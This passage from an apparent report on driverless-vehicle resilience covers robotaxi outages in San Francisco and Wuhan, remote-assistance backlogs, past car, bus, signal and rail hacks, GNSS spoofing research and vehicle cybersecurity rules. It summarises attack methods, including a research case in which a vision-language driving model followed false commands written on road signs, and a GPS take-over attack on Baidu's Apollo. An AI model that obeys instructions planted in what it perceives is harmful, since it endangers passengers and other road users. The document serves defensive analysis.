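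Waymo has since made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. The second change should help more because the cars then send fewer requests, but the marking has to reach them over a link. If a power cut also took down the mobile phone network, the marking would have to arrive before the network failed, unless the cars could recognise a regional outage by themselves after meeting several dead signals in a row.

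The company told the commission that it saw no safety or reliability issue for the state to regulate. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, disagreed at a hearing on 2 March 2026. In *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), she says police and other responders have to move robotaxis themselves and are becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo knew of only two cars that responders had moved during the blackout. Both accounts can be right, because Carroll was describing a pattern that went beyond one evening, and a company may not hear of every car that blocked a fire engine but that nobody had to move.

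In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, argued that the jams call into question the cars' classification as "level 4". A level 4 vehicle has to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith considers it arguably level 3, a class that relies on a person to step in. He also asked what would have happened if all wireless communication had failed. With his colleague Matt Wansley, he has called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and a population that depends on driverless cars.

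### How a backlog grows

A queue of requests grows when they arrive faster than the staff can answer them:

*growth of the queue per minute = requests per minute − (agents ÷ minutes per request)*

The following illustration uses invented figures because Waymo has not published the number of requests or its exact handling time. In it, 30 agents are free to answer questions about traffic signals, and each answer takes one minute. That is longer than Waymo's "matter of seconds" but allows for a confusing street in the dark.

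| Illustrative case | Requests per minute | Agents | Minutes per request | Change in the queue per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 20 | 30 | 1 | No queue forms |
| Blackout | 40 | 30 | 1 | +10 |
| Blackout, each answer takes twice as long | 40 | 30 | 2 | +25 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 40 | 60 | 1 | −20 |
| Blackout, cars already know of the outage | 10 | 30 | 1 | −20 |
| Blackout, link lost | 40 | 0 | n/a | +40 |

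In the plain blackout case, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait ten minutes. Either telling the cars about the outage or doubling the staff clears the 300 in a quarter of an hour. An operator can do the first in advance, but would struggle to find 30 trained people at five o'clock on a Saturday.

The formula becomes less accurate as the queue lengthens. A waiting car doesn't usually send a second question, which slows the queue's growth. But it may block the car behind, whose software then sends its own question. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the blackout and pointed out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

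Waymo's published figures allow a rough check on the cause. If nearly all of the 7,000 or more dark-signal crossings that day fell between noon and the suspension of service, there were about 20 a minute. Seventy agents who each took 30 seconds per request could answer 140 a minute, so even if every crossing had produced a request, the peak would have had to exceed seven times the average to overwhelm them. This estimate favors Waymo, because the 70 agents also serve its other cities and the figure dates from two months later. Still, a shortage of agents seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either few agents were trained for these requests, or the answers took much longer than usual, or the peak was extremely sharp. Smith had suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause long delays even with enough staff.

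### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan, in central China, is the largest base of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. On the evening of 31 March, the service's cars began stopping in the road. Traffic police started receiving calls at about 8:57 PM, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). If these figures are correct, that was roughly a quarter of the service's fleet of about 400 in the city. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the robotaxis, but police reported no injuries.

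Several robotaxis had stopped on elevated ring roads, where traffic moves fast and there is nowhere to walk. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) described passengers who could open the doors but were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a person and then left the car.

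Rider support failed along with the cars. Lu Guanggu was stranded in one on the Third Ring Road. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, and that after about half an hour a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". According to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a report by the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, the car drove itself to the shoulder after nearly two hours, but he didn't dare to get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 PM.

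Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published a confirmed cause. After an initial investigation, the police called it a system failure, and city officials promised to publish their findings. When FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on the service's return in September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed the problem.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars probably stopped at once because of a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system, and that a failure of the driving software was less likely. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were.

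The other explanation is that Baidu did it by accident. Carscoops, relaying Nikkei Asia, cited an unnamed person who said Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. It put the number of cars at around 200. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that also draws on Nikkei, presents the order as a preliminary finding of the investigation and says the final report was due by the end of May.

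Lu's car seems to have been able to drive, since it eventually reached the shoulder by itself. That fits either explanation, but the two call for different remedies. If the connection failed, the cars needed a better plan for losing it. If the engineers gave the order, the connection was working, and the cars needed a rule for refusing such orders. A car that can reject a dangerous path from an adviser should also be able to reject an order to stop in the middle lane of a ring road, whether the order comes from a careless engineer or an attacker.

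The Chinese government reacted quickly. In April, four central bodies, including the transport and public security ministries, called in eight companies and local officials and told the companies to check their own systems. China also stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's sources as relayed by 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or enter new cities, and nobody had said when this would end. Services that already held licences continued in other cities, but Apollo Go's Wuhan service closed for four months. It reopened in early August in three districts away from the busiest central streets, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

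A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the links more directly. It would require the driving system to work out a reasonable response on board when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and would forbid leaving the problem to remote staff. The United States had no federal law on the safety of driverless vehicles as of May 2026, so the equivalent assurance there depends mostly on company design and state permits.

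### What the car would have to carry

Isolation means disconnecting a system while it continues to deliver its service. None of the seven American companies has shown that its vehicles could be isolated in this sense. Zoox makes the strongest claim, that its software can "fully operate" without the connection to remote staff, but its example is pulling over. Pulling over protects the passenger, but if a whole fleet does it at once, the city loses the service and perhaps some kerb space to the stopped vehicles.

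Without live links, every car in a fleet would need a stored map, a stored route to the depot and enough reserve charge to get there. The software would have to handle dark traffic signals, school buses and police gestures by itself, or turn around and take another street. The cars would make more mistakes or take more detours, but outsiders can't estimate how many because the companies keep secret how often cars request remote help. The software would also need a time limit for resolving a situation, after which it would move the car out of the lane instead of waiting for help.

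Some stretches of road have no safe place to stop. The car would have to identify these before entering them and avoid any it could not reliably get through. Passengers would need doors that open without power or permission, and clear instructions in the cabin, since their phones might not work in the same outage. Police and firefighters would need a way to move the car by hand, which is harder to provide in a vehicle with no steering wheel, such as Zoox's.

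These measures would let a fleet cope with hours without a connection, and they are worth having even if the links stay on the rest of the time. Permanent disconnection would have greater drawbacks. Passengers could not book, so the cars would have to run on fixed routes or wait at stands like ordinary taxis. The operator would also lose its quickest way to deal with a software flaw. If one car dragged a pedestrian, as a Cruise car did in 2023, the company could not halt the others by radio, and they would keep driving with the same software until each returned to a depot.

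## How connected vehicles, roads and railways have been attacked

If a company can halt its whole fleet by radio, an attacker could use the same route. Researchers have taken over cars through most of their connections, but malicious attackers have rarely done so. The attacks differ most in reach. Some work on one car from a few metres away, and others on one car anywhere in the country. An attack through the maker's servers can affect a whole fleet, and an attack on traffic signals or railway radio affects whichever vehicles or trains are passing.

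### The network inside the car

A car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run the brakes, the engine, the door locks and the radio. They exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a controller area network (CAN) bus. Every unit on a bus receives every message, and in the original design nothing in a message proves who sent it. An attacker who has hijacked the radio can therefore use it to send a steering command that appears to come from the parking assistant.

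Most cars have several internal networks, called buses. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) reports that, according to industry experts, carmakers often put the brakes and the radio on separate buses for bandwidth or ease of integration, rather than for security as the researchers had assumed. A few units connect to two buses and relay messages between them, so an attacker who controlled the media player in the researchers' test car, a mid-priced saloon, could control everything else.

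A gateway connects a vehicle's buses and passes only the messages on an approved list. It might let the radio read the car's speed, so that the volume can rise with the road noise, but block any brake command from the radio. It does much the same job as the firewall between a waterworks' offices and its pumps. Fiat Chrysler began fitting gateways around the 2018 model year, and independent garages then needed the company's authorisation for some repairs.

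A gateway runs its own software, which an attacker may be able to replace. In 2016 researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, hacked into a Tesla Model S through its web browser, rewrote the gateway's software and applied the brakes from 12 miles away. In 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive hacked into a 2020 Nissan Leaf through its entertainment system's Bluetooth connection and turned the steering wheel.

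Driverless cars make it harder to isolate the brakes from the mobile network, because the driving computer has to command the brakes and also receives destinations, maps and advice over that network. A gateway can block messages from the radio to the brakes, but it has to let the driving model's commands through.

### One car, nearby or far away

In 2010, researchers showed that a laptop plugged into a car could release or apply its brakes. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could cut the brake lines. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues, from the same research group, answered this objection by taking full control of a car without touching it, through a music disc, a Bluetooth phone, a garage's diagnostic tool and a call to the car's built-in cellular modem.

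Some of these routes were slow. To connect their own phone over Bluetooth, the researchers had to stay near the car while a laptop guessed the pairing code, which took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes in three trials. More worrying, the team wrote a program that spread from one diagnostic tool to the next over a garage's Wi-Fi and could infect every car that came in for service. Even a car without a modem would be exposed, much as a waterworks with no outside connection is exposed to its contractor's laptop.

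In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, the security researchers Valasek and Miller (2015) repeated the long-distance attack on a car that anyone could buy, the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They had compared many models on paper and chose the Jeep partly because its radio was connected to both of the car's data buses. They entered the radio over Sprint's mobile network, but had to rewrite the software on a second chip before they could reach the buses. They could then affect steering and braking on a vehicle anywhere in the United States without touching it.

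The researchers who hacked the Jeep could carry out the most dangerous attacks only at low speed, because these relied on diagnostic functions meant for use in a repair garage. The Jeep also resisted an attack that had worked on a Toyota. When the Toyota's brake unit received both real and forged messages from the collision-prevention system, it acted on whichever came more often. In the same situation, the Jeep's brake unit switched collision prevention off. This is a sensible design, though the driver still loses a safety feature.

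Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers hacked a Jeep. In a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company wrote that the attack had required physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The researchers needed a Jeep to study, but could then attack others remotely.

Closing the network route to the cars was much faster than updating their software. The researchers first reported a weakness in October 2014, and told the company in May 2015 that it could be reached over the mobile network. Fiat Chrysler released new software on 16 July. On 22 July the carrier closed that route for every car at once, as CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) also records. A risk remained within about 30 metres, mainly for the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot.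 Owners received the software on USB sticks, by post or through dealers. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), 38% of the vehicles had the remedy by late October 2015, 68% by the following January, and 99% only by July 2017.

Tesla, by contrast, sent its cars an over-the-air fix for the Keen attack within ten days. A car without an update channel cannot be fixed that quickly.

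Skilled researchers can still find flaws easily. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that researchers at a contest in Tokyo in January 2026 demonstrated 76 flaws unknown to the makers and won $1,047,000. Synacktiv, a French security company, combined two of them to take over a Tesla's entertainment system through its USB port. Most of the other targets were entertainment units sold separately from the car, or chargers for electric cars. One team installed the video game Doom on a charger, and several altered the signal that a charger sends to the car. Checkoway and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that a compromised charger might be a way into any car connected to it.

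The number of flaws found is a poor measure of the danger on the road, because the contest pays for flaws in chosen devices, and taking over a screen does not by itself give an attacker control of the brakes. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* names Tesla as a sponsor, so at least one carmaker would rather pay to learn about its flaws than wait for attackers to use them.

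### A whole fleet through its maker

Cars are built to accept commands from their maker's servers, so an attacker who controls those servers doesn't need to defeat each car's defences. The security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues have shown this twice using ordinary website flaws.

In June 2024, Curry and other researchers found that they could use a Kia's licence plate alone to gain the ability to send it commands, in about 30 seconds. *Hacking Kia* lists well over a hundred versions of Kia's models that they could locate, lock, unlock and start, including some whose cameras they could also use. Cars with the necessary hardware were vulnerable even if their owners had never subscribed to Kia's connected service. Kia fixed the flaws and told the researchers that nobody had used them maliciously.

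On 20 November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah took over an employee's account on a Subaru staff website, which gave them access to practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could remotely start or stop a car and see a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her car's account and unlocked the car, and she received no notification. Curry wrote in *Hacking Subaru* (January 2025) that Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it.

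Neither list of functions includes steering or braking, so these flaws were mainly useful to thieves and stalkers. Curry first tried Subaru's customer app and found it well protected. The staff website had broader powers and weaker protection. He doubts that such systems can be made secure while they give so many employees so much access by default. The equivalent in a driverless fleet is the software staff use to dispatch and advise the cars or, at Tesla, even drive them slowly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Waymo's overseas assistance staff an added cybersecurity risk because their offices may be subject to foreign rules.

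The risk may come from a vehicle's own maker. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside underground mines, to cut off outside signals. *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. That access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and the onboard cameras were not connected to the internet.

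Ruter found that the supplier could stop a bus remotely, but found no evidence of a plan to do so. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the system was not well hidden, whereas one would expect a secret off switch to be. Yutong told the Guardian that it encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance and improvement. The Danish operator Movia, citing the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings, said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, and that the problem applied to all vehicles with this kind of electronics. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ruter, since a supplier that can't steer a bus may still be able to stop it.

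The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the manufacturer's country from that of the bus's age. VDL's bus had no remote access because it could not receive updates over the air, but a newer VDL bus might have had it. The trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, in *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, criticised Ruter for coordinating publication with a newspaper. Yutong complained to the magazine that Ruter had communicated with the company only on request.

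Ruter's remedies are relevant to isolation because it kept the buses in service. The Yutong bus is easy to cut off from outside because its critical functions have a single access point. Ruter planned firewalls under its own control and stricter terms for future purchases. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached a bus. A delay does little harm when an update can wait a day, but it would also hold up an urgent correction.

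### Signals and tracks

An attacker can also disrupt traffic without hacking a vehicle. In 2014 Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a network of nearly 100 traffic signals, with permission from a local road agency. The signals communicated over unencrypted radio, and the equipment still had its factory passwords. The researchers could change the lights on command.

They could not cause a collision by giving crossing streets a green light at the same time, because the signals' conflict detector would have prevented it. But an attacker could trigger the detector and leave the junction's lights flashing until a technician reset it. If done across a city, this would resemble the San Francisco blackout. The maker of the controllers replied that it had followed the industry standard, and that the standard didn't include security.

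Polish railways had a similar weakness by design. A "radio-stop" is a short sequence of tones on the railway's analogue radio that makes nearby trains brake. The system does not check who is sending the signal, so that anyone on the railway who sees danger can use it. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody used it to stop about 20 trains near Szczecin, and more incidents followed elsewhere over the weekend. Some of the transmissions included the Russian anthem. Nobody was hurt and services resumed within hours. Police in Białystok arrested two Polish citizens, one of them a police officer.

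The designers of the radio-stop accepted false alarms because a stopped train is usually safe. The same reasoning works badly for road vehicles because no signalling system stops the traffic behind them, as passengers in stationary taxis found on Wuhan's ring roads.

American freight trains carry a radio device on the last wagon. It reports brake pressure to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear in an emergency. In July 2025 CISA warned that the radio protocol lacks proper authentication, so an attacker who forged the locomotive's messages could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. Neil Smith, one of the researchers CISA credits, says he first reported the problem in 2012. The industry plans to replace tens of thousands of devices, starting in 2026.

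CISA and Smith disagree about the urgency. A CISA official said the railways had known about the problem for over a decade, and that an attacker would need access to the line, specialised equipment and a good knowledge of the protocol. Smith thinks the equipment is cheap and the attack easy. Even if CISA is right about the difficulty, leaving a known flaw open for more than ten years is a bad sign for any plan that depends on closing paths quickly. The device uses neither AI nor an internet connection, so a search for either would miss it.

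### Altered signs and misleading scenes

A driving model responds to signs, lane markings and other road users. Researchers have known since the 2010s that a few stickers can make an image-recognition model misread a stop sign. Most of that work tested academic models, so it did not show whether the attacks would affect cars on sale.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published attacks against the sign-recognition systems of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most carried over poorly to other cars. Overall success was much lower than the academic results suggested.

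One likely reason is that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the camera for the whole approach, because a single correct reading is enough for the system to keep the sign in memory. This storage also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, since one brief false reading may persist.

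Some driving research uses newer models that process language as well as images, so that they can reason about unusual scenes. These models may have a different weakness, which is that they can follow false commands written on signs. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues placed such signs in a model's view, and it followed the commands in about four-fifths of the driving tests. A human driver would recognise most of these signs as a prank. The tests used a research model, however, and a commercial car has other sensors and software that might overrule it.

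Crude methods also work. In March 2025 the video maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A car with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, stopped in the same test. The Tesla was using Autopilot, an older driver aid, so the video is weak evidence about Tesla's newer software. In 2023 activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stayed still until somebody removed the cones.

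A second source of information helps against these attacks, which firewalls don't stop. Lidar can check whether an apparent road is really a wall, and a stored map can include the stop sign. The map needs regular updates, which require one of the links that isolation would remove. False satellite signals can also mislead a car, but a car that checks its position against its cameras and map depends less on satellite signals.

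### Harm by real attackers

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker remotely crashing a moving car. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that there had not been "a single real world incident" of unlawful remote hacking of its vehicles (The Christian Science Monitor, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*). When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, it listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration. Movia likewise knew of no case of anyone deactivating a Danish bus.

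Car thieves are the exception, as they routinely relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside, and some plug into the car's wiring to imitate the key. Each attack steals one car and needs someone standing beside it. The cases below had wider effects.

| Year and place | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Los Angeles | Two traffic engineers tampered with signals during a labour dispute | Delays at four junctions; the city took days to restore normal control |
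| 2008, Łódź, Poland | A 14-year-old switched tram points with a home-made remote control, according to police | Four trams derailed and 12 people were hurt |
| 2010, Austin, Texas | A former employee of a car dealer used its system for immobilising the cars of customers in arrears | More than 100 cars would not start or sounded their horns |
| 2022, Moscow | Attackers sent false bookings to drivers for Yandex Taxi | Dozens of taxis converged on one area and caused a traffic jam |
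| 2025, San Francisco | About 50 people booked Waymo cars to one dead-end street as a prank | Waymo suspended bookings nearby for the night |

None of these attacks required as much skill as the Jeep attack. Two involved current or former insiders with working access, and two used only bookings. The last two also affected dispatch, which a driverless fleet relies on more than a fleet with drivers does. A driver in Moscow could at least notice the jam and turn round.

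The rarity of attacks on moving cars is only partly reassuring. Crash investigators may not look for signs of intrusion, and companies may not find them. Attackers have also had little reason to sabotage cars, because theft pays better and the work takes a long time. Valasek and Miller described the Jeep attack as the culmination of three years of research. AI systems that can find flaws in unfamiliar software would shorten that work, and a large fleet of driverless taxis would be a more attractive target for anyone who wants to block a city's streets.

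### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, refuse to approve a new type of car, bus or lorry unless an authority has certified that the maker has a system for managing cyber risk during development, production and use. The authority must renew the certificate at least every three years. To get approval, the maker must also show that it has assessed the risks to that vehicle type and dealt with them. It also has to watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authority at least once a year.

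The rule has covered new vehicle types in the European Union since July 2022 and all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because the older design did not comply. The United States does not apply the regulation, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how a manufacturer can do this work. Engineers list what could go wrong with a component, trace how an attacker could cause it, and rate the potential damage and the difficulty of the attack. They derive a risk value from the two ratings and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular defence, such as a gateway or encryption.

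Regulation 155 partly addresses attacks on a fleet. It requires vehicle makers to consider protections against the threats in its annex, which include the abuse of a maker's servers to attack vehicles, the abuse of staff privileges and the loss of a server on which vehicles rely. ISO/SAE 21434 is less help, because it allows engineers to consider outside servers but leaves them out of its scope. Its damage ratings concern harm to road users and have no separate scale for the number of vehicles affected at once, so a flaw that can stop one bus could get the same rating as one that can stop 300.

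The Subaru flaw affected cars in Japan more than two years after the country began applying Regulation 155. Many of those cars were older than the rule, so this is only weak evidence against it. Still, regulators approve each vehicle type separately, while the staff website served every type. The regulation also assigns protection of the vehicle to its maker. It gives an operator such as Ruter no right to hold back the maker's updates or disconnect the maker's SIM card, and it doesn't limit how many vehicles one account may command in a minute. A rule to prevent fleet-wide stoppages would probably need such a limit.

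## Dependence on satellite position and time

Removing a car's modem and update channel still leaves one radio, the satellite receiver. Power companies and mobile phone networks have similar receivers on their roofs, mostly for setting clocks. All of these receivers use signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), the best known of which is the American GPS. Anyone with a transmitter close enough can drown out or imitate these signals, however well the operator has isolated its networks.

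### From arrival times to a position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts its own coded pattern, along with its orbit and the time. The signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres or more to the ground. A receiver measures when the pattern arrives, subtracts the time of sending and multiplies by the speed of light. The receiver's own cheap clock is slightly wrong, so every result contains the same mistake:

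*measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock*

That leaves four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving for them also corrects the receiver's clock. A receiver at a substation never moves, but it provides time accurate to well under a microsecond for the price of an antenna and a small box.

Light travels 299.8 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in timing a satellite's signal makes the calculated distance to that satellite wrong by about 300 metres. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount, the calculated position is still right and only the clock is wrong. An attacker can therefore shift a substation's time without changing its reported position.

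A GPS signal reaches the ground with about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, roughly a hundredth of the noise in the receiver. The receiver can pick it out only because it has a copy of the signal's pattern and can add up many repetitions. A one-watt transmitter a kilometre away, with a clear line of sight, delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, more than a million times as much. At ten kilometres, its signal is still more than ten thousand times as strong as the satellite's.

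Jamming drowns out satellite signals so that the receiver cannot determine its position. Spoofing sends imitation signals so that the receiver reports a false position or time. Jamming is easier to notice because the position disappears, whereas a spoofed receiver may appear to work normally.

Researchers tested jamming and spoofing at Jammertest 2024, a field test around the Norwegian village of Bleik. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that a jammer of 1 to 1.6 watts substantially degraded a receiver's accuracy. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that in a high-power test, the jamming was more than 250 times stronger than the satellite signal up to 73 kilometres away. The organisers followed the jamming with spoofing, which deceived the smartphones' location services in most of the test cases.

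### A radio input crosses an air gap

A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to any other system. A substation can have no data cable leaving the site and still take its time from a satellite antenna on the roof. Disconnecting the network does not protect that antenna, and it may remove the other clocks staff could have used to check the satellite time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* tells operators to end their dependence on time services from corporate and internet sources. A rooftop receiver is the obvious replacement, but it also relies on an outside source.

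A satellite receiver gives an attacker much less access than a network cable does. It normally accepts only position and time, so an attacker can't use it to send an order to a pump. An AI intruder on the internet can't use it at all without controlling a transmitter within range. But the American rule on connected vehicles excludes receivers that cannot transmit, which makes sense for stopping a car from sending data to China but less sense for stopping somebody from deceiving the car.

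### How a driverless car combines its sensors

A driverless car has to know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. GNSS with corrections from ground stations can be that accurate in the open, but buildings block and reflect the signals. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (2026) lists bad weather, interference and weak coverage as further causes of outages, so a car needs other ways to find its position even if nobody attacks it.

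Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, from which the car calculates how far it has moved. Small errors add up, and the calculated position eventually drifts off the road. Comparing successive lidar scans has the same weakness (*Odyssey*, 2025). A stored map reduces the drift because each match against it gives the car a fresh position. Waymo (2020) says its cars cross-reference maps with live sensor data "rather than rely on GPS".

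Even map-matching often starts from GNSS. *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) notes that most methods for places with poor reception still assume a rough satellite position, which narrows the search to one part of the map. The test vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) matches lidar scans to a map while driving, but its engineers make sure it has clear satellite reception when it starts up. A taxi depot could remove the need for reception at startup by storing each car's parking space. Doing without reception would be harder for a car that restarts on an unfamiliar street.

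Many systems combine these sources with a Kalman filter, a method that weights each measurement by its uncertainty. The inertial sensors first predict where the car should be, and the filter then corrects the prediction with a position from GNSS or lidar:

*new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)*

*K = P ÷ (P + R)*

P and R are the variances, or squared typical errors, of the prediction and the measurement. If both typical errors are 10 centimetres, K is one half, and the filter moves the car's estimated position halfway towards the measurement. A common safeguard rejects any measurement that differs from the prediction by more than about twice the expected error in that difference, which gives a cut-off of 28 centimetres in this invented example.

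If rain degrades the lidar matching and the prediction's typical error grows to 30 centimetres, K rises to 0.9 and the cut-off to 62 centimetres. The filter then follows GNSS almost completely and accepts a much larger false shift. This is sensible when the satellite signals are genuine, because GNSS is then the best information the car has.

### Shen's attack and what came after

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) looked for such moments in the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo system, which combined GPS, lidar and inertial sensors. Engineers generally expected this combination to defeat spoofing, and it mostly did. In 71% of the results, even the most effective false signals moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres. An attacker needed a shift of more than 90 centimetres to push a car off the road and 2.4 metres to put it in the opposite lane.

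In a few cases the error grew exponentially. The false GPS position pulled the software's position estimate away from the lidar's until the software began rejecting the lidar data as faulty. The researchers called this a take-over and designed an attack around it. The attacker follows the car, introduces a small sideways error, and increases it once the car's movement suggests that the position estimate has become uncertain.

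The team tested the attack on six recordings of real drives. With two minutes to attack and the best settings for each recording, it pushed the car off the road at least 97% of the time and sent it the wrong way at least 91.3% of the time. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. When the researchers had to choose the settings from other drives, as a real attacker would, the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. Random false positions almost never worked against Apollo's software.

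The researchers did not attack a real car, citing the cost and the law, and they assumed that the attacker could track the victim accurately from a second vehicle. In simulation, the attack made a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier and a traffic sign. Apollo, which Baidu makes, was the only production-grade software they could obtain, so the results don't show whether Waymo's cars had the same weakness. Each attack also needs a vehicle close behind the victim, which makes it a poor way to stop a fleet.

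Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, tested a defence in which a camera uses lane markings to check whether the car is really in the middle of its lane. On recorded drives, this check caught every attack with no false alarms, and it also worked on a car-sized test chassis. It needs painted lines, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in places without them. The team did not test an attacker who deceives the positioning system and the lane camera together.

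Once the defence detects an attack, it stops the car in its lane. On a motorway, this may be nearly as dangerous as the crash an attacker wanted. A better response would let the car keep driving on its remaining sensors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, tried this with a camera and a detailed map, and recovered the car's position in a simulator and on recorded data.

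Attacks have also advanced. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that combining sensors helps when an attacker deceives one of them, but that attackers who adapt to the combination can still bias the result. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) found that false laser returns can also mislead map-matching, so replacing GNSS with lidar would not remove the risk. The paper advises against relying on lidar alone where safety is at stake.

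Some spoofing checks require network connections or AI, which an isolated or AI-free car would lack. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) compares the satellite position with positions from communication networks, which a disconnected car can't obtain. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a model that processes images and language. According to the paper, a careful spoofer can pass numerical checks by keeping the false route consistent with the car's motion and the road network. Lane detection generally uses a neural network as well. Making a car harder to deceive by radio may therefore require more embedded AI.

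Cars can also pass a false position on to others. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested commercial units that exchange messages between vehicles and the roadside. The units accepted false positions and speeds of up to 200 km/h without detecting the attack. Messages containing this false data could cause false collision warnings in cars whose own receivers were working properly.

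### Interference in the air and at sea

Most published cases of road vehicles deceived in this way come from experiments. Aircraft have faced real interference for years, much of it a side effect of armies jamming drones in wartime. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, calls military forces the most significant source of the deliberate interference that affects civil flights.

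IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts GPS losses in data recorded from aircraft, so its figures don't depend on pilots filing reports. The table shows them alongside cases registered by Latvia's air navigation service, as reported in bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights in IATA's programme | Cases in Latvian airspace |
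|---|---|---|
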